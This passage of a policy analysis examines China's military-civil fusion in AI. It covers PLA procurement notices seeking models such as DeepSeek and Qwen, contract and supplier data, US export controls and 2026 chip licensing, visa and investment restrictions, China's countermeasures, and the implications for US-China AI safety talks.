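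Newer purchases appear in a joint report published on 20 November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. The investigation was mainly about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The committees also examined PLA procurement records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an Indian news agency's account of the findings, describes these notices:

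- In October 2024 the PLA wanted to run the GLM models of Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer, on a military office network.
- In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could support work with both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
- In May it asked for comments on a project to develop software and AI agents on a network with no internet access, using DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax.
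- On 2 July it requested DeepSeek or Qwen for medical records and clinical decisions.
- On 10 July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems. The model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

The committees also reported that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. Cyber specialists would have an obvious reason to be interested in Zhipu. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found in September that the company's newest open-weight model could build complete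 cyber exploits by itself. Still, the visits are much weaker evidence of cooperation than a contract would be.

These notices make it harder to tell whether fusion works, because a contractor can download Qwen, install it on military servers and sell the result to the PLA. Alibaba needs no weapons licence or relationship with any officer for this, and its name may never appear among the winning bidders. Airbnb told the House investigators that it runs customised Qwen models for customer support and has no commercial agreement with a Chinese model developer. The PLA can obtain the same models in the same way. Civilian AI would then reach the armed forces because Chinese companies publish good models, with little help from fusion policy.

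### Has fusion widened the supply?

The main evidence that fusion has worked is the range of suppliers. In 2023 and 2024, over 70 per cent of the PLA's repeat AI suppliers were nontraditional vendors, and two-thirds of those vendors were less than 15 years old. Civilian universities were doing applied military research, and Tengden had sold the PLA a complete combat drone. McFaul and colleagues conclude that Beijing's efforts to bring in new suppliers "may be yielding results". The contract data also gives firmer support to Kania's impression that private participation has grown, at least for AI.

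Private companies were already prominent in this market by 2020, which makes it harder to say when the change happened. For an earlier study, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), CSET searched more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment, held by 273 suppliers. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, so the presence of such companies in 2023 and 2024 is not a new result of recent policy. The rise from 343 contracts to 2,857 does not measure growth, because the two studies used different definitions and periods.

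The same study estimated that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, while the later public notices record about $270 million a year. The methods differ here too, but if the estimate is even roughly right, the data behind the optimistic case leave out most of the spending.

One reason to doubt that fusion works is that state-owned companies took most of the recorded contract value. Licensing, secrecy and their protected position in major weapons still favour them. Even among public contracts, 25 organisations won 23 per cent of the total. The PLA's small AI contracts could be easy to concede to newcomers because they do not threaten the defence groups' main business.

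The suppliers' locations also give the sceptics some support. Of the 331 repeat suppliers whose headquarters CSET could locate, 97 were in Beijing, where many of the defence groups, ministries and leading universities are. Sichuan and Shaanxi, old centres of the arms industry, had 27 and 23. Zhejiang, the home of Alibaba and DeepSeek, had only five. Guangdong is a partial exception, because it has no large traditional defence industry but had 20 suppliers, 16 of them nontraditional. Overall, being close to established military customers seems to matter more than being in a strong civilian AI region.

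Both sides can be right about different parts of the market. The PLA has many suppliers for small AI projects, but the large contracts still go mostly to the organisations that had them before. Neither side can show whether having more suppliers has made the PLA better at using AI. Probasco and colleagues had no information on the technical quality of the systems or on how many the PLA adopted, and one good system in daily use might matter more than a hundred small prototypes.

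### Separating the Commission's effect from the growth of Chinese AI

McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether fusion policy caused the trends they found. China's civilian technology industry grew enormously over the same two decades, and a military that wanted AI would probably have bought more of it from private companies even without a fusion strategy.

The suppliers' founding dates make it difficult to judge how much fusion policy contributed. About ten of the 338 organisations were founded each year from 2000 to 2012, but 73 nontraditional vendors were founded between 2015 and 2017. Xi announced fusion as a national strategy in 2015, and the PLA opened its tender site that January, so policy may well have encouraged some founders. The Commission began work only in 2017, too late to explain the start of the jump. The numbers for later years are hard to interpret because the three-year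 rule kept many young companies out of the 2023 and 2024 tenders.

The most useful addition would be a series of contracts from 2015 onwards, all sorted by the same method. It would show whether private companies' share rose after the Commission's decisions on procurement and entry barriers or had already been rising steadily. Researchers would also need to compare military sales with sales to civilian public buyers, such as hospitals and city governments. If private AI companies' share grew just as quickly among civilian buyers, the industry's growth would be enough to explain the military gains. Faster growth in military sales would strengthen the case that fusion policy had an effect.

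The demonstration zones that the Commission approved in March 2018 offer another way to test whether fusion works. Researchers could compare companies inside the zones with similar companies elsewhere, before and after approval, to see whether those in the zones became more likely to obtain licences and win PLA contracts. CSET's data includes one suggestive case. Beijing Magicode, which sells combat simulators and won three contracts, has its offices in a military-civil fusion industrial park in the capital. But Magicode might have chosen the park because it already had military customers, so its location does not prove that the park helped it.

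Even if the policy had a clear effect, the Commission might not have caused it, since other bodies run the tender site, handle licences and provide much of the investment money. To credit the Commission, researchers would need to trace a particular decision from its meetings to one of these bodies, then to a company that won work because of it. Internal directives, licensing records and fund accounts could make that possible, but the Chinese authorities publish few of them. No CSET study has traced a contract to the Commission this way.

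## How the United States and its allies have responded, and what China answers

### From named users to whole classes of goods

US export controls traditionally depended on who would receive a product and why. Exporters stated both, and officials could usually accept a civilian customer with a civilian purpose. Military-civil fusion gave officials a reason to distrust this check, because a Chinese company or university might later pass technology to the PLA even if the exporter had honestly stated a civilian use. Christopher Ford, then the State Department's assistant secretary for non-proliferation, argued in 2019 that any technology within China's reach would go to its armed forces if Chinese officials thought it useful.

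This argument requires only a risk of transfer, so Washington did not have to show that the Commission or anyone else had arranged a transfer. That suited regulators who cannot inspect Chinese companies. But the argument has no obvious limit, because almost any civilian product might help an army. Over time, US policy moved from naming military users to restricting whole classes of goods, especially advanced chips.

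The Entity List is the oldest of the main tools. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, first published it in February 1997 to identify organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes (BIS, 2024). The bureau later widened the grounds for listing to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. In December 2020 it listed SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, citing "China's military-civil fusion (MCF) doctrine" and SMIC's dealings with the military industry. Two years later it added CETC's Nanjing institute, which US officials linked to developing and buying AI chips for military modernisation.

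The Commerce Department can still grant licences for exports to listed companies, so listing is not an embargo. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* covers approvals for listed Chinese companies in just the first three months of 2022.

A listed company can also buy through an unlisted affiliate. On 30 September 2025 Commerce extended the restrictions to any entity at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed organisations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended this rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

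The military end-user rule of April 2020 reduced the need to list companies by name. The US Commerce Department already required licences for certain goods intended for military use in China. The new rule covered more goods and extended the requirement to sales to military users, whatever the purpose. It defines military users to include anyone whose work is intended to support military uses, so a private company can qualify. In the rule's text, Commerce asked exporters for more diligence because of China's "widespread civil-military integration". The definitions were still in force in January 2026, when Commerce used them in its new conditions for chip sales. The rule's weakness is that it relies on exporters to discover military work that their customers may hide.

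The controls of 7 October 2022 applied to products more than to users. Exporters needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to anyone in China, whether a video-game company or a missile institute, and Commerce normally refused. The rule cited China's "military-civil fusion development strategy" among its reasons. In its 2024 summary, the bureau called its broader approach "more durable and effective" than focusing solely on particular entities and case-by-case reviews. A buyer cannot escape such a rule by setting up a new company in China, although Costello's network of 374 organisations suggests that smugglers and resellers can get around it.

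### AI chip sales to China in 2026

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. The presumption still applies to more powerful chips and to sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad, so a Chinese company might get H200s for a data centre in China but not for one in Malaysia.

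Applicants must show that American customers will not face shortages. For any chip model, the total computing power sent to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Applicants must also confirm that the chips are not for military use or a military user, that no party to the sale is on the Entity List, and that the buyer screens anyone who will use the chips remotely.

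The rule does not mention military-civil fusion. One of its main safeguards is an assurance about end use, and the argument about fusion had given reason to doubt such assurances. Checks on remote users supplement the signed promise, but much of the information still has to come from the Chinese buyer.

US chip export rules are hard to apply to open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen. The PLA has asked for systems that run Qwen. If a buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence. Read literally, this rule could stop Alibaba from publishing a Qwen model trained on licensed chips. But the rule does not mention public release, and American officials would struggle to prove which chips were used to train a model.

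Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some buyers were added only after the department cleared their licences. The approvals itemised in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) allow these four companies to buy at least 272,000 chips, about 31 per cent of the total approved. The January rule permits these sales because it excludes companies on the Entity List but does not mention the Pentagon's list.

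Far fewer chips may have arrived. The licence tables, dated 11 May, list the sales as "Approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Deliveries then picked up, and in the third quarter Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. By mid-November it had stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

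In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Kessler argued that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Lawmakers and expert witnesses warned at a January hearing that wider access to such chips could greatly help China's AI and military ambitions, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, says that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

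Commerce allowed more direct sales while tightening the rules on rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had already reminded exporters that they need licences to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added restrictions on overseas data centres that provide such companies with large amounts of computing power, with an exemption for commercial recommendation systems. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

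The resulting policy is inconsistent. A Chinese headquarters is enough to trigger the restriction on rented computing power, in line with the reasoning of 2022, but Commerce is again willing to judge buyers individually for direct sales of H200s.

### Visas, prosecutions, blacklists and investment

In 2020 the State Department campaigned to persuade foreign governments, companies and universities that fusion was a threat. Its fact sheet described fusion as an effort to build the world's most advanced military, partly with stolen technology, and noted that Xi personally chaired the Commission.

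That May, Proclamation 10043 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to any organisation that "implements or supports" the fusion strategy. Undergraduates were exempt. The proclamation defined fusion as acquiring and diverting foreign technology for military use, whereas the Commission's known agenda mostly concerned procurement, logistics, standards and entry barriers at home. The US government did not publish a list of these organisations, so applicants could not be sure whether their university counted. CSET estimated in 2021 that the order could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year.

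The Justice Department's China Initiative, launched in November 2018, targeted economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to China rather than stolen secrets, and several failed. The department ended the initiative in February 2022, partly because it had created a perception of bias against people of Chinese descent.

Congress defined "Chinese military companies", which the Pentagon lists, to include "military-civil fusion contributors" to the defence industry. A company can qualify as a contributor by being in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, a category similar to the demonstration zones that the Commission approved in 2018. The list mainly affects a company's reputation and its access to Pentagon contracts, and does not itself prohibit exports.

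In November 2020 President Trump banned Americans from buying shares in companies that the Pentagon had named. In his order, he accused China of "compelling civilian Chinese companies to support its military and intelligence activities". That accusation overstates the legal position, because CNAS found no statute that forces companies to take part in military-civil fusion. President Biden revised the share ban in 2021. In 2023 he ordered separate limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. These limits took effect in January 2025, and Congress put outbound investment controls into law in December 2025.

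American allies have mostly restricted particular transactions and research partnerships. Britain's National Security and Investment Act lets ministers block deals, including intellectual property licences. In July 2022 they used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company, because the technology might have military uses. Since 2024, Canada has refused federal grants for research in sensitive fields, including AI, if anyone on the project is affiliated with a listed foreign institution. The list includes the Seven Sons of National Defence. Researchers can check Canada's list in advance, but they cannot do the same under the US Proclamation 10043.

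### How official reports have judged fusion

In its 2024 report to Congress, the Pentagon treated military-civil fusion as a continuing national strategy despite China's change of wording, and linked it to the integrated national strategic system. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, examined fusion alongside AI in its 2019 annual report and warned that ordinary commercial and academic ties could benefit the PLA.

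The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary advisory body, was also worried about technology transfer, but in its 2021 final report it favoured targeted controls coordinated with allies. It particularly emphasised the equipment for making advanced chips, because only a few countries supply it. This approach does not require identifying every Chinese company with a military customer, which has proved very difficult.

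### Suppliers that the lists miss

The vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in CSET's contract data are not under US sanctions. Many of the suppliers also have research facilities or commercial operations abroad. McFaul and colleagues conclude that restricting traditional defence suppliers may do less to slow the PLA than it once did.

The speech company iFlytek shows how hard it is to keep a list up to date. Commerce put iFlytek on the Entity List in October 2019, officially for its role in repression in Xinjiang, not for fusion. iFlytek owned iFlytek Digital at the time but reportedly sold its shares in 2021. iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group, so McFaul and colleagues see a continuing link. In 2023 and 2024, iFlytek Digital won 20 AI-related PLA contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and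 another for a decision-support system. CSET does not report whether iFlytek Digital is itself on the Entity List.

The suspended 50 per cent rule would probably not have covered iFlytek Digital through its former parent, because the rule is based on ownership by listed organisations, and executives who hold shares personally are not the listed company. The military end-user rule might apply, since iFlytek Digital does work for the PLA, but only if the exporter knows about that work and the product is on the rule's list. The chip controls would apply in any case. The best argument for regulating goods is that Commerce can require a licence for an advanced chip without knowing who owns iFlytek Digital.

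The Entity List restricts what a company can buy from abroad but cannot stop the PLA from hiring it, so the 20 contracts do not show that the sanctions on iFlytek failed. CETC's 54th Research Institute is also on the list and still won seven AI-related contracts. To judge the controls, we would need to know whether listed suppliers deliver worse products or deliver them later because they lack American parts, and award notices do not record this.

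Adding every known supplier to the list would be possible but not very effective. Most of the nontraditional vendors are small, and their owners could register new companies. The PLA might also stop publishing the notices that identify its suppliers.

Broader bans avoid the problem of names but affect many people with no connection to the PLA. After a congressional report in September 2024 criticised research ties with China, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the University of California, Berkeley ended one with Tsinghua. Both Chinese universities do work for the PLA, so the concern was reasonable, but such partnerships also include research with no military use. McFaul and colleagues warn that blanket restrictions could damage American science, and that acting without allies could make American technology companies less competitive or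 cut researchers off from scientific networks abroad. They recommend assessing individual organisations and projects, which requires far more staff and data than a ban.

### What China answers

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokespeople say that combining military and civilian development is common international practice, and that the United States does it too. After the November 2020 share ban, the ministry accused Washington of smearing military-civil fusion for political reasons and of misusing national security to hold back Chinese companies.

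The comparison is largely right about methods. The Pentagon funds university research, invests in start-ups and buys AI from commercial companies, and its Defense Innovation Unit was a model for the PLA's office in Shenzhen. Much of Chinese fusion policy is meant to reproduce what American officials regard as a strength of their own system.

China's comparison with American practice is weaker on companies' freedom to refuse. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested publicly. A Chinese company could hardly refuse the PLA so openly, though firms such as Didi have resisted official requests more quietly. The US government can also compel companies to prioritise defence orders, but companies can challenge those orders in independent courts. The comparison also doesn't answer the American complaint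 about stolen technology, because a domestic procurement policy does not justify theft abroad.

The charge that Washington misuses national security has some support. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi challenged its place on the Pentagon's list. The Pentagon had based its case partly on an award that the Chinese government gave to Xiaomi's founder. A US judge found the evidence too weak and blocked the designation, and the Pentagon then removed the company.

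China applies the same reasoning to American buyers and, like Washington, has moved from restricting military customers to restricting whole classes of goods. In December 2024 it banned exports of dual-use goods to US military users or for military purposes. The same announcement also stopped, in principle, all exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. China has suspended the restriction on these materials until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The suspension does not cover the ban on military buyers.

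Both governments now bargain with these measures. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports a two-month extension from 10 November, almost exactly the period for which Washington extended its suspension of the 50 per cent rule. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the steps followed a trade call between the two sides, and quotes Chinese experts who want Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage. China uses its own controls in the same way, but the bargaining still weakens the American claim that the 50 per cent rule is necessary for security.

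### Fusion and cooperation on AI safety

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

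Fusion gives opponents of cooperation a serious argument that even a purely civilian exchange might help the PLA use AI sooner. A Chinese laboratory that learns how to make a model more reliable could pass the method to the PLA, and more reliable models work better in weapons and command systems. American participants could not easily check where the knowledge went.

Supporters of a safety dialogue with China can argue for it from the same facts. If Chinese military systems use civilian models, they inherit the models' faults, and a failure during a crisis could endanger Americans. The PLA is already asking for DeepSeek and Qwen, so refusing to discuss safety would not stop it from getting civilian AI. Discussing safety research that is already public would also give China little that it could not get on its own.

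The strength of the fusion argument against cooperation therefore depends on what the two sides share. The argument is weak against a hotline for incidents or a promise like the one Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, because these transfer almost no technology. It is much stronger against joint engineering work or access to unpublished models, which could benefit the PLA in ways that are hard to detect.

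Fusion also affects who needs to take part in talks. Chinese civilian officials and company scientists can discuss how models fail, but they cannot commit the PLA to anything. A promise about military decisions needs the backing of the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Without a written text, the two sides could later disagree about what he accepted in November.
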